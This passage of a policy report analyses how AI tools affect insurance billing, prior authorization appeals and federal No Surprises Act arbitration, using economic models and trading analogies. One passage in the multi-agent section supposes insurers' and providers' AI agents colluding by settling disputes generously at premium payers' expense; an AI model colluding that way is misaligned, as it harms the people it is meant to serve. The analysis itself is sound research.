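Participants in PHTI's workshop generally favored adjusting prices. PHTI suggests that in the near term insurers consider changing what they pay for selected DRGs, and for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding suddenly becomes more intense. In the longer term, insurers could revalue procedure codes and DRGs to reflect how AI changes the time and effort each service takes. PHTI also proposes that providers disclose when AI helped choose a code, which would fill the largest gap in the Blue Cross research.

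Targeting sudden increases would spare a rural hospital whose codes haven't changed. But it would also penalize a hospital that had under-recorded illness for years and then started recording it correctly, while a hospital that had always billed too high would keep its advantage. PHTI acknowledges the value of fuller records, which could direct money to patients who need more care and to the providers who treat them.

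Revaluing a DRG for everyone avoids that unfairness but creates another. In the maternity example, suppose 4% of mothers have severe anemia that costs the hospital $2,000 extra to treat. Software then adds another 8.3% with mild anemia that costs only $200 extra. The average extra cost of a patient with the diagnosis falls to

(4 × $2,000 + 8.3 × $200) / 12.3 ≈ $785

An insurer that sets the higher tier by average cost would now pay $785 extra instead of $2,000. A hospital that records both groups would break even. A hospital without the software, which still bills only for its severe cases, would lose about $1,215 on each of them. Even an accurate repricing therefore pressures hospitals to record as much as other hospitals do.

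Splitting the diagnosis by severity would solve this problem, since the insurer could pay $2,000 for severe anemia and $200 for mild. But classifying a patient's anemia as severe rather than mild would then raise the payment by $1,800, so audits would have to check that classification. Trilliant's researchers point out that AI scribes make such audits easier, because the detailed notes that support a higher code also give the insurer more evidence to check it against.

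## Federal arbitration of out-of-network bills, 2022 to 2026

A hospital and an insurer with a contract can settle a dispute over codes by renegotiating prices, but an emergency doctor without a contract with the patient's insurer has no agreed price to start from. Since 2022 the No Surprises Act has let the two sides take such disputes to federal arbitration, and in 2025 providers filed about 150 times as many disputes as officials had expected. The government publishes the offers and outcome for each decision, so this growth is much better documented than the "bot wars" over prior authorization, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to it.

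### From a bill to an arbiter's choice

Before the act, an out-of-network doctor could bill the patient for whatever the insurer hadn't paid. The act bans these surprise bills for emergency care, air ambulances and out-of-network doctors at in-network hospitals. The patient pays the in-network share, and the provider and insurer have to settle the rest.

The insurer has 30 days to make a first payment or refuse one. A provider that finds the payment too low has 30 business days to start a negotiation, which lasts another 30 business days. If that fails, either side has four business days to file a dispute on a federal website. Providers file more than 99% of disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025).

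A federally certified private firm arbitrates the dispute after checking that it is eligible. A dispute is ineligible if, for example, a state's own surprise billing law applies, the patient's plan doesn't cover the service, or the provider skipped the negotiation. The provider has to declare when filing that the dispute qualifies.

Each side then submits an offer without seeing the other's, and the arbiter must pick one of the two. Arbiters have to consider the qualifying payment amount (QPA), the insurer's median in-network rate for the service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. They also consider factors such as the doctor's training and how sick the patient was, but not the provider's original charge.

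Both sides pay an administrative fee, which was $115 until June 2026 and is now $15. The loser also pays the arbiter's fee, which is $425 to $800 for a single dispute in 2026. A side that submits no offer or doesn't pay its fees loses by default.

Congress meant arbitration to be a last resort. The arbiter must choose one of the two sides' offers, which is supposed to discourage extreme ones. If the insurer offers $200 and the arbiter thinks $300 is fair, a provider that asks for $390 should win because its offer is closer, while one that asks for $410 should lose. Both sides therefore have a reason to move toward the middle.

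### More disputes and larger awards

The yearly counts below come from CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026), except the 2026 count, which comes from *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, an analysis by Georgetown University researchers Hoadley and Watts.

| Year | Disputes filed | Decisions won by providers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 15 April | 200,184 | |
| 2023 | 679,317 | about 80% |
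| 2024 | 1,463,868 | about 85% |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 | 88% in the first half, 85% in the second |
| 2026, to the end of June | 1.75 million | |

Officials had expected about 17,000 disputes a year, or 22,000 by another federal estimate that included air ambulances.

When providers won in 2025, their median award was 4.45 times the QPA, almost the same as in 2024. But the top tenth of their awards were at least 17.7 times the QPA, up from 12.3 times in 2024. Some specialties did much better than others.

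| Median award to winning providers, as a multiple of the QPA | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Radiology | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Surgery | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Neurology | 9.7 | 14.6 | 24.5 |

Neurology awards rose by half in 2024 and by two thirds in 2025. One possible reason is a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers on Amazon. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* notes that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has previously paid for out-of-network care. If those payments include earlier awards, each win supports a higher offer the next time. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the fall in radiology awards in 2025 suggests that any such loop doesn't operate in every specialty.

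The neurology awards also suggest that the two-offer system isn't restraining providers as intended. If an insurer offers the QPA and a provider asks for 24.5 times as much, the provider's offer is closer to the arbiter's idea of a fair price only if that price is more than 12.75 times the QPA. Either arbiters consider the QPA far too low for these services, or they aren't choosing the offer closer to the price they consider fair.

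Arbiters' decisions also vary widely. Hoadley and Watts found that in the last quarter of 2025, the arbiter iPRO ruled for providers in 99.4% of disputes, with a median award of six times the QPA. Medical Evaluators of Texas ruled for providers in 54.5%, with a median award of 1.6 times the QPA. The arbiters most favorable to providers also handled the most cases. Arbiters have a financial reason to be generous to providers, because providers get the first say in choosing an arbiter and arbiters earn nothing from disputes they find ineligible. The pattern doesn't prove that this incentive affects their decisions, since providers with unusual cases may prefer certain arbiters. Some arbiters say that high awards reflect insurers' defaults and incomplete submissions.

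Defaults explain little of providers' overall win rate. In the second half of 2025, providers won 90% of default decisions, which made up 17% of the total, but they also won 84% of the rest. However, the Congressional Research Service attributes most of the rise in providers' win rate between 2023 and 2024 to insurers defaulting more often.

Insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of the disputes filed in the second half of 2025, while arbiters found 19% ineligible, down from 69% in the first half of 2022. The gap between challenges and findings in 2025 could mean that arbiters let many ineligible disputes through or that insurers object too often, but the public data aren't enough to tell which.

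Arbiters have largely caught up with the volume of disputes. They closed about 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, more than providers filed in that period, and the median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. By then, 98% of all disputes filed since 2022 were either closed or less than 30 business days old.

### HaloMD and the claim about AI

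The ten largest filers accounted for 66% of disputes in the second half of 2025, and the top three for 38%. Two of those three, TeamHealth and SCP Health, are medical staffing groups. The third and largest, HaloMD, is a Texas company founded in 2022 that files disputes for providers. *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Hoadley, Watts and colleagues) reports that HaloMD's share rose from 1% of disputed items in 2023 to 22% of disputes in the second quarter of 2025.

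The insurer Anthem has sued HaloMD in several states. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Ohio, Anthem accuses HaloMD and several affiliated medical companies of using AI to flood the system with ineligible disputes "at an industrial scale". Anthem calculates that about 40% of their disputes that reached a decision were ineligible. It alleges that they gave false negotiation dates and plan types to get past the website's checks, and that they filed in large bursts so that insurers couldn't contest every case.

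These are allegations, and the one about AI relies on HaloMD's marketing. Anthem quotes the phrase "at scale" from HaloMD's website and points out that the company promotes its use of AI. This is reasonable evidence that HaloMD uses some AI, but not that the AI chose ineligible disputes or entered false dates. Hoadley and Watts also cite STAT's reporting that HaloMD allegedly told employees to move quickly through submissions without verifying required steps. If so, rushed employees caused at least part of the problem.

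HaloMD argues that insurers are trying to intimidate doctors into accepting low payments. The California Medical Association filed a brief supporting the company in Anthem's California case. *Why HaloMD became a target* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that providers regard the company as vital to practices seeking fair payment.

So far the courts have sided with HaloMD. In the spring of 2026 Judge Karen Scott dismissed the California case. Healthcare Dive reports that she found no convincing evidence of willful fraud and that she noted insurers can object to ineligible disputes during arbitration. In July Judge Thomas Thrash dismissed a similar case in Georgia. According to Healthcare Dive, he reasoned that the case would require him to second-guess arbiters who had already decided the disputes were eligible. He also found it "highly plausible" that the insurer routinely made lowball offers to increase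 its profits, according to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*.

Anthem's parent company, Elevance, said it would appeal both decisions. A Texas court also dismissed a suit by another insurer. As of July 2026, cases were still pending in Ohio and in Pennsylvania, where the insurer Highmark sued HaloMD in June. The dismissals came before any trial, so no court has established how many of HaloMD's filings were ineligible or what its software did.

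### Would providers have filed anyway?

High awards, rather than AI, could explain much of the growth. Suppose an insurer has paid $200 for a service and offers the same amount in arbitration, while the provider asks for $600. The arbiter charges the loser $500. The table shows the provider's expected gain from filing, before staff costs.

| Provider's chance of winning | With a $115 administrative fee | With a $15 fee |
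|---|---|---|
| 85% | $150 | $250 |
| 60% | −$75 | $25 |
| 45% | −$210 | −$110 |

At an 85% win rate and the old fee, filing is profitable if preparing the dispute costs less than $150. If software cuts that cost from $200 for a clerk's work to $20, a $50 loss becomes a $130 gain. At a 45% win rate, the dispute wouldn't be worth filing even if the software were free. Automation and high win rates therefore reinforce each other's effect on filing, but cheap preparation leads to many disputes only if providers win often enough.

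The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the original cause. Providers filed 40 times the expected number of disputes in 2023, when HaloMD accounted for about 1% of disputed items. HaloMD contributed more to later growth. Filings rose by about 600,000 between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. HaloMD filed roughly 230,000 disputes in the first half of 2025, so those disputes can account for at most about two fifths of the increase, and less if some of its clients would have filed without it. The 230,000 excludes any disputes HaloMD filed under clients' names, and other large filers may also use AI.

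To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know when each filer adopted automation and check whether its filings then jumped compared with those of similar providers that won just as often. If software were the main cause, filings over small amounts should have grown fastest, because the cost of staff time is a larger share of the possible award in those disputes. Filings should have grown fastest where awards rose most if awards were the main cause.

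The public data include the parties and their offers, but not how anyone prepared a filing. The total amount awarded rose by 264% in 2025 while filings rose by 75%, so the growth didn't come only from small disputes. High awards were probably the main reason to file, and software seems to have made them easier to pursue.

### Virginia's 252 cases

Virginia offers a rough test because it has its own arbitration system. Hoadley and colleagues report that the state handled 252 cases from May 2024 to May 2025, and that providers won 45% of them. In about the same period, providers filed more than 34,000 Virginia disputes in the federal system. Providers could presumably use the same billing companies and software in both systems.

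The two systems cover different patients. State law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, unless they opt in. That alone is unlikely to explain a 135-fold difference. Some providers may also have sent disputes to the federal system that belonged in the state one, because they were much more likely to win in the federal system. Anthem alleges that SCP Health filed disputes that were ineligible for federal arbitration on a large scale, including 943 of the 954 it filed on one day.

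Anthem credits Virginia's more even results to explicit limits in the state's process and guidance from its officials. Elsewhere, providers won about 60% of cases in Washington, 66% in New Jersey and 81% in New York. In Texas, the state system received more than 500,000 cases in one year, although about two thirds settled during a 30-day negotiation. Texas also had the most disputes in the federal system, with 524,630 in the second half of 2025. State arbitration can combine low volume with balanced outcomes, as it has in Virginia, but it doesn't guarantee either.

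### Automation by insurers and arbiters

Much less is known about automation on the insurers' side. One mid-size plan quoted by Hoadley and Watts had "well over 400 people just working IDR disputes", which suggests much of the work was still manual. Defaults, few of them by providers, fell from 22% of decisions in the first half of 2025 to 17% in the second. Insurers therefore seem to be coping better, but that could reflect more staff, better software or both.

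CMS credits some of the improvement in speed to two additional arbiters and to automated checks on the filing website, which now screens for duplicate disputes and blocks filings whose dates break the rules. These checks can catch honest mistakes, but the date check won't stop a filer who enters a false date.

Arbiters closed about twice as many disputes in 2025 as in 2024. They may have used AI, but nobody seems to have published how much of their work they automate. Hoadley and Watts complain that outsiders can't see how arbiters reach their decisions. Federal arbitration is therefore an example of heavy, partly automated filing, but not yet a documented case of automation on both sides.

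### A 90-day circuit breaker

The No Surprises Act includes a pause similar to a trading halt. After an arbiter decides a dispute, the party that filed it can't start another against the same opponent over the same or a similar service for 90 days. The two sides are supposed to use the decision as a guide to settle similar bills in the meantime. After the 90 days, the provider normally has 30 business days to file any disputes it couldn't settle.

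CMS's June 2026 report to Congress found no clear sign that the cooling-off period works. Filings rose steeply every year despite it, and parties filed about 11% of disputes after a cooling-off period had expired, so at least some had waited without settling. CMS has little information about what happens in negotiations. It also has no comparison group without a cooling-off period, so it can't rule out that disputes would have grown even faster without one.

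Insurers and providers now also argue about the cooling-off rule itself. Insurers object to 11% of disputes because they say the cooling-off period hasn't ended, and arbiters reject about 4% for that reason. An association of health plans told CMS that some providers use different arbiters for disputes with the same plan, which makes violations harder to spot. Highmark alleges in a lawsuit that HaloMD filed new disputes over the same procedure codes within days of a decision, and sometimes on the same day, according to Becker's *Highmark sues HaloMD, provider group over No Surprises ‘exploitation’*. HaloMD called the suit an attempt to intimidate doctors.

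Providers complain instead that the periods can overlap. An emergency practice might already have four disputes with arbiters, all over the same code and insurer. If the decisions come on days 0, 80, 160 and 240, each one restarts the 90 days, and the practice can't file a new dispute until day 330. Some providers told CMS that they could be shut out for years. The risk is greatest for air ambulance companies and emergency doctors, who repeatedly bill the same few codes.

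Unlike a trading halt, the cooling-off period starts after a single decision and applies to one provider, one insurer and one kind of service, so it can't respond to a surge in total filings. Unsettled claims also pile up during the wait, as the simulated trading agents' orders did during a pause.

The pause lets the insurer keep the disputed money for at least another three months. Hospitals say they also lose the threat of arbitration, which is often their only leverage. The law requires CMS to look for insurers that exploit the pause by denying or underpaying claims. CMS said it hadn't received complaints about any specific insurer doing so, though providers complained in general about low first payments.

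### The 2026 rule

In May 2026 the government finished a major revision of the process. It had earlier proposed raising the administrative fee from $115 to $150. Instead, it cut the fee to $15 to make arbitration more accessible, according to Tiber Creek Group's *The Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule* (2026). The lower fee took effect on 11 June. Regulators who charged traders for messages wanted fewer of them, but the agencies expect that the lower arbitration fee may increase the number of disputes, according to Holland & Hart's *Revamp of the No Surprises Act Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Process*.

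The lower fee should matter most for small claims and for providers that win less often. In the earlier example, a provider with no staff costs needs to win 68% of its disputes to break even under the old fee and 57% under the new one.

The rule also changes batching, which lets a provider combine similar claims in one dispute. For negotiations that start on or after 1 November 2026, a batch can contain up to 50 items, and the wait after its decision is 30 business days (about six weeks) instead of 90 calendar days. But the provider has only four business days after the wait to file, down from 30, according to CMS's *Notices* (2026). Single disputes keep the 90-day wait. ACR's *IDR Final Rule Initial Summary* reports that radiologists had asked for a wait of one business day, but the agencies replied that shortening the wait further for all claims would undermine its purpose.

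A new website, the IDR Gateway, began accepting disputes on 13 November, and almost all filers will have to use it after 15 January 2027. It verifies users' identities and links disputes to organizations. That should make it easier to check a filing against the filer's history and so enforce the cooling-off period.

The available figures can't yet show the effect of the lower fee. MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections* gives an official count of 1,433,289 disputes from January to May 2026, or about 287,000 a month. Subtracting that count from the half-year total leaves about 317,000 for June. Filings had been growing by roughly 4% a month since the second half of 2025, so June would have had about that many even without the lower fee. Providers that opened a negotiation because of the lower fee also couldn't have filed before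 July, since the negotiation takes 30 business days.

### What arbitration costs

Hoadley and Watts estimate that arbitration cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025, including $16.6 billion in 2025 alone. The total consists of $15.6 billion in awards above the QPA, $2.7 billion in fees, and $4.2 billion in the two sides' own administrative costs. They calculated the last figure by multiplying the number of disputes by $857, the government's estimate of what the two sides together spend preparing each one. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded the work.

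The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) put the 2025 figure lower, at $8.39 billion. It counted only the extra money that plans owe, and where possible it subtracted the insurer's actual first payment and the patient's share, rather than the QPA, from the award. Those amounts became public only for disputes from the third quarter of 2025, so EBRI had to estimate the earlier part of the year (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). EBRI also assumed that insurers pay every award in full.

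The different definitions explain only part of the gap. Without fees and administrative costs, the Georgetown figure for 2025 would still be about $12.6 billion. Some of the remaining difference comes from 27 extremely large items, totaling nearly $2 billion, that EBRI left out, perhaps because it suspected errors. EBRI's figure is probably the better guide to what plans owe, at least for the months with actual payment data.

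Providers object that the QPA understates market prices, so measuring awards against it exaggerates the cost. They won some support in August 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against parts of the government's method for calculating the QPA. But in the Georgetown estimate, Hoadley and Watts found that doubling the QPA would reduce their 2025 total by only about $2.3 billion, because the awards were so far above the QPA.

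A stronger objection is that neither estimate compares spending with what it would have been without the law. Out-of-network doctors often charged high prices before 2022 too, and patients paid part of them. HaloMD published its own study claiming that the act has saved at least $1 billion on out-of-network emergency care. *HaloMD says No Surprises is lowering spending on emergency care* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that independent experts doubted the study's methods. What spending would have been without the law is still a fair question, even if that study doesn't settle it.

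EBRI's figure equals about 0.6% of employer health plan costs, and Paul Fronstin, EBRI's research director, expects a small effect on premiums. A UnitedHealthcare official put the increase in the company's commercial premium costs at 2% to 6%. Some plans may well face much higher costs than average, but insurers also have a reason to blame arbitration for higher premiums.

Most of this money moves from insurers, employers and their members to providers, but the money spent on fees and paperwork is used up in the dispute itself. That spending came to roughly $4 billion in 2025, or about $1,550 per dispute. Most decisions that year seem to have concerned services with a QPA of $100 to $500, though one dispute can cover many such services. The $1,550 includes $857 from an official estimate made before the system opened, and software has probably reduced that amount for the largest filers. An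 insurer that still answers each dispute by hand would have saved less.

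## Which trading failures can recur in disputes between agents

The Flash Crash was over within minutes, whereas a dispute in federal arbitration takes weeks, and filings have multiplied over four years. A lesson from trading applies to insurance only if it holds despite such differences.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete can collude. All three can occur in insurance disputes. A request that stalls over a missing document is miscoordination, since both sides need a complete file. A dispute over six therapy sessions is conflict. If the two sides' agents settled every dispute generously and the people who pay premiums bore the cost, that would be a kind of collusion.

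### How the cases differ

| Case | What the software reacts to | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Who pays | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Public prices and volume | Seconds to minutes | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | Investors who sold low | Any trader, at once |
| Knight | Customers' orders, but not its own trades | Minutes | Only at a loss | Knight | Knight, by disconnecting |
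| Race for speed | Prices on other exchanges | Microseconds per race, years of spending | No | Investors, through wider spreads | Any firm that gives up the profits |
| Simulated trading agents | A headline and the price | Minutes | No | The agents' owners | The agents, by selling |
| Prior authorization and appeals | Messages between two parties | Days to months | A denial, but not the wait | Patients and both sides' staff | Either side, when a contract ends |
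| Hospital billing codes | Payment rules and other providers' codes | Months to years | Partly, through audits | Premium payers and hospitals without AI | Either side, when a contract ends |
| Federal arbitration | Earlier payments and awards | Weeks to months | Rarely | Insurers, employers and their members | Providers, by not filing |

Insurance disputes have no close counterpart to a sudden, market-wide crash, mainly because a denial is a private message from one insurer to one provider. In a market, everyone responds to the same public price, so one firm's selling on 6 May 2010 affected thousands of programs whose owners had no dealings with that firm.

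Insurance has slower shared signals than trading does, such as average billing codes and past arbitration awards. Shared software could create a faster one. If a dozen insurers used the same review tool and its vendor released a faulty update, all of them might refuse to cover the same test on the same morning. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of networks of similar agents.

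Traders can also leave the market at once, and the fall in 2010 became severe when buyers withdrew. An insurer can't stop answering claims for an afternoon, because contracts and legal deadlines oblige it to reply. Insurers and providers part slowly, when their contracts end. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Dunn and colleagues showing that providers become less willing to contract with insurers that deny claims aggressively. Losing access to the local hospital this way may matter more to a patient than any single denial.

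Stock trading also differs from insurance claims in who can intervene. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents governed by one organization, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents with no common authority. Stock trading and insurance claims both belong in the second group. But an exchange handles every order in its own market and can pause them all, while no one handles every insurance claim. Testing by each company can't make up for the lack of a central operator because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some failures arise only when different organizations' agents interact.

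### Who files when filing is cheap

Four small models illustrate which mechanisms could carry over from trading to disputes between agents. Their numbers are invented, so they can't show how large any effect is in practice.

The entry model describes which denials providers appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, with values spread evenly between $0 and $500, and every appeal has a 40% chance of winning. If an appeal costs a provider *c*, it is worth filing when the denial is worth more than *c*/0.4. At a cost of $176, the threshold is $440, and only 12% of the denials exceed it. At $5, the threshold is $12.50. Each appeal costs the insurer $45 to review.

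| | Appeal costs $176 | Appeal costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 1,200 | 9,750 |
| Successful appeals | 480 | 3,900 |
| Providers' cost | $211,200 | $48,750 |
| Insurer's cost | $54,000 | $438,750 |
| Total cost | $265,200 | $487,500 |
| Total cost per successful appeal | $552.50 | $125 |

Total cost nearly doubles even though each appeal is 97% cheaper to file. Providers save money, but the insurer's costs rise eightfold, so the insurer has a strong reason to automate its reviews. If it could review an appeal for less than about $22, total cost would fall below its original level.

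Partial automation can cost more than either no automation or full automation. In this model, total cost is highest when an appeal costs $77.50. At that price, an appeal is cheap enough to file often but still takes a good deal of someone's time. Providers file 6,125 appeals, and the two sides together spend about $750,000.

The value of the extra appeals depends heavily on the 40% chance of winning. AcademyHealth (2026), a health policy research organization, cites a federal inspector general's finding that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that were the chance of winning, nobody would appeal at $176. At $5, providers would file about 9,230 appeals and win 1,200 of them. The two sides together would spend $385 per win, while the average win would be worth $269. Such appeals could still be justified if a treatment is worth more to the patient than its price.

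Court filings are a partial test of the entry model, because people without lawyers now have cheap drafting software too. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool.

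Some of these plaintiffs might otherwise have hired a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models this choice formally. Suppose a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person who drafts alone puts in effort worth $1,000 and wins 30% of the time. Drafting alone is then the best choice for disputes worth roughly $3,300 to $6,700. If AI cuts the effort to $100, the range widens to roughly $330 to $9,700. Of the disputes this adds to the range, only those worth less than about $3,300 are new to the courts, because people with the larger ones would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

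Cohen-Sasson's counts suggest that most of the additional cases are new. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, while cases with lawyers fell by about 1,020. Even if all of those 1,020 cases had been filed without a lawyer instead, they would explain less than half of the increase.

The link to AI is less certain. Cohen-Sasson couldn't observe who used it and looked for typical signs of it in the text. Those signs appeared in 13.9% of freely written complaints in two large case categories, after subtracting the rate of false alarms in older documents. That seems too few to account for the whole rise, though the method presumably misses complaints that people drafted with AI and then edited heavily, or planned with AI but wrote themselves.

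*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) searched more widely, for surges in demand on public services in 12 countries. From 2,288 candidate services, it identified 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. In nearly all 84 cases, people used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand. These cases show that officials in many places believe AI is increasing demand. They can't show how often easier filing leads to a surge, because the search was for surges. The paper also found that only some of the increases began around the release of ChatGPT.

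The greatest near-term risk is expected in services that offer money but whose complicated forms used to keep people away. Insurance appeals fit that description well.

### When more argument changes nothing

Cheap software also affects how much each side puts into a dispute. Economists often study this with a contest model named after Gordon Tullock. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side writes *x* pages, the other writes *y*, and a page costs *c*, the first side's expected gain is

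*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

Each side keeps adding pages until another page costs as much as it is expected to bring in. When both sides pay the same price per page, they stop at

*x* = *y* = *V*/(4*c*)

Each side therefore spends *c* × *x* = *V*/4, whatever a page costs. In a dispute over $1,000, each spends $250, which buys five pages at $50 each or 250 pages at $1 each. Each side's chance of winning is one half in both cases, so cheaper writing saves neither side any money. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to read the 500 pages that the two sides produce at the lower price.

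If only one side has the software and its pages cost a tenth as much as its opponent's, it wins 91% of the time. Each side spends only about $83, because the opponent has largely given up. Once the opponent buys the same software, the odds return to even and each side spends $250 again. A hospital that measured its results soon after adopting such a tool could therefore accurately report lower costs and more wins, then lose both gains when its opponent adopted the tool too.

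*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a similar incentive in patent applications and academic papers. Broader and more comprehensive submissions tend to do better, so applicants want to add claims, pages and references. The work of writing used to limit how much they added. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written also contained markedly more citations than the others.

But many insurance disputes are not contests of this kind. If a plan covers a scan after six weeks of failed treatment, a record of those six weeks should be enough, and another 200 pages won't help. In such cases, software saves both sides money. The need for physical evidence also limits escalation, because software can't generate a legitimate measurement of a patient's knee. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that submissions grow more slowly where much of the work can't be done on a computer, as in clinical trials. The contest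 model fits best where a person has to weigh competing arguments, as with borderline medical need, the severity of a diagnosis or a fair price in arbitration.

### When an appeal provokes a denial

Neither calculation so far lets the insurer change its policy. Suppose that each extra appeal leads it to deny more claims, and that those denials lead to *g* further appeals. The further appeals have the same effect, so one extra appeal eventually becomes

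1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.5 the total doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. Here *g* is the loop gain that sent the price of a book about flies to $23 million, applied to a whole population of disputes.

Cheaper filing can raise the gain, *g*, even if the insurer's behavior stays the same. Suppose the insurer tightens its criteria after losing money on appeals, and issues one new denial for every two appeals. When an appeal costs $176, providers appeal 12% of denials, so *g* is 0.06 and the insurer's response adds only 6% to the number of appeals. At $5, they appeal 97.5%, so *g* is 0.49 and the response nearly doubles the number of appeals. If the insurer instead issued 11 new denials for every ten appeals, the same drop in cost would raise *g* from 0.13 to 1.07, and appeals would multiply until they exceeded staff capacity or someone changed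 the rules.

An insurer might equally respond by denying fewer claims. In the entry model, a denial that is certain to draw an appeal saves the insurer money only if the claim is worth more than $75. Below that, paying the claim costs less than reviewing the appeal and losing 40% of the time. An insurer that noticed this would stop issuing the 1,250 denials of claims worth between $12.50 and $75, and appeals would fall from 9,750 to 8,500. Cigna's process for denying small claims in bulk made financial sense partly because Cigna expected few appeals.

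The number of denials might not reflect either response. Axios' *Why prior authorization woes haven't disappeared* (2026) reports data from Silna in which large insurers denied fewer than 1% of prior authorization requests but approved about 15% of those for physical, occupational and speech therapy only in part. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells AI tools to providers. Still, an insurer that approves 12 of 18 sessions leaves less money in dispute than one that refuses them all, so the provider has less reason to appeal.

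No published study seems to have measured *g* for insurance. A researcher would need to find providers that began appealing more often for an unrelated reason, such as a new software contract, and then check whether insurers changed their decisions for those providers' other patients.

### Why delays can come suddenly

A department can absorb more appeals for years and then fall far behind within months. Suppose a doctor at an insurer needs half a working day for an average appeal, and so can handle ten a week. If appeals arrive at random, and some take longer than others, the simplest queueing model gives

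average time = half a day / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the doctor's capacity in use.

| Appeals per week | Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 working day |
| 8 | 80% | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 90% | 5 working days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 10 working days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 50 working days |

Going from eight appeals a week to nine adds two and a half days, which a manager might not notice. Another 10% adds nine weeks and takes the average well past the 30-day deadline for ordinary Medicare Advantage appeals. At ten or more a week, the backlog has no stable level. (The figures are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity takes many months to reach them.)

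The late trade reports of 2010 and Knight's lagging monitoring tool were versions of this problem. Insurance queues would build up more slowly but could last much longer, as Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals did.

Federal arbitration has so far avoided this outcome, and decisions became faster in 2025 even as filings rose. Arbiters earn a fee for each eligible dispute, so more cases can pay for more staff. Public agencies with fixed budgets don't have that income, and Schmitz and colleagues note that many of them already run close to capacity. An insurer can hire more doctors, but every appeal costs it money, so it has less reason than an arbiter to expand quickly.

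### What effort used to reveal

The selling program in the Flash Crash relied on trading volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, and the number of appeals can mislead in a similar way. When an appeal took a doctor an hour, filing one suggested that the doctor thought the patient needed the treatment.

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) explain why a tedious process can be useful. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another, and an official can't tell them apart. An "ordeal" that lowers each applicant's well-being by 11 units will deter the second applicant but not the first. If software reduces that loss to one unit, both will apply. The method works best when the ordeal is hardest on people who need the benefit least.

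Prior authorization has some of this effect. Brot and colleagues studied low-income people in Medicare's drug program. Medicare had assigned many of them at random to plans that required approval for different drugs, so similar people faced different rules. Requiring prior authorization for a drug reduced its use by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug, and the rest took none. Abolishing the requirements would have raised drug spending by about $96 per person per year and saved about $10 in paperwork.

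Most of the reduction probably came from requests that doctors never made. Brot and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies, that plans rejected about 4% of requests. Of 100 patients who would otherwise have taken a drug, 73 still got it, which at that rejection rate implies about 76 requests. The plans would have rejected about three of those, and the doctors of the other 24 patients never asked. Some of those doctors presumably expected a refusal, and would still not ask if software filled in the form. Others may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork, and would ask if software did it for them.

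Cheaper paperwork could also encourage insurers to require approval more widely. In a simulation by Brot and colleagues, extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved. If software cut the paperwork to almost nothing, that cost would no longer outweigh the savings, and patients would face more refusals.

It is less clear whether effort identifies the right patients. Brot and colleagues estimate that the drugs patients went without were worth about $56 per person per year if the process deterred only those who valued them least, but about $207 if it deterred patients at random. The net saving of $86 lies between these estimates, so whether it exceeds the value of the lost drugs depends on which patients were deterred.

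Gandhi and Shi (2025), in *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits*, found evidence that effort alone is a poor way to screen for need. In 2006 Medicare began to cap physical therapy at $1,740 per patient per year unless the provider documented a need for more. Spending fell by 8%, with no sign of harm to patients' health. Medicare's denials accounted for 58% of the savings and fell mainly on patients with less need. The other 42% came from patients who stopped before reaching the cap, and they cut back regardless of need. If appeals work the same way, insurers will lose little information when software removes the effort of filing them.

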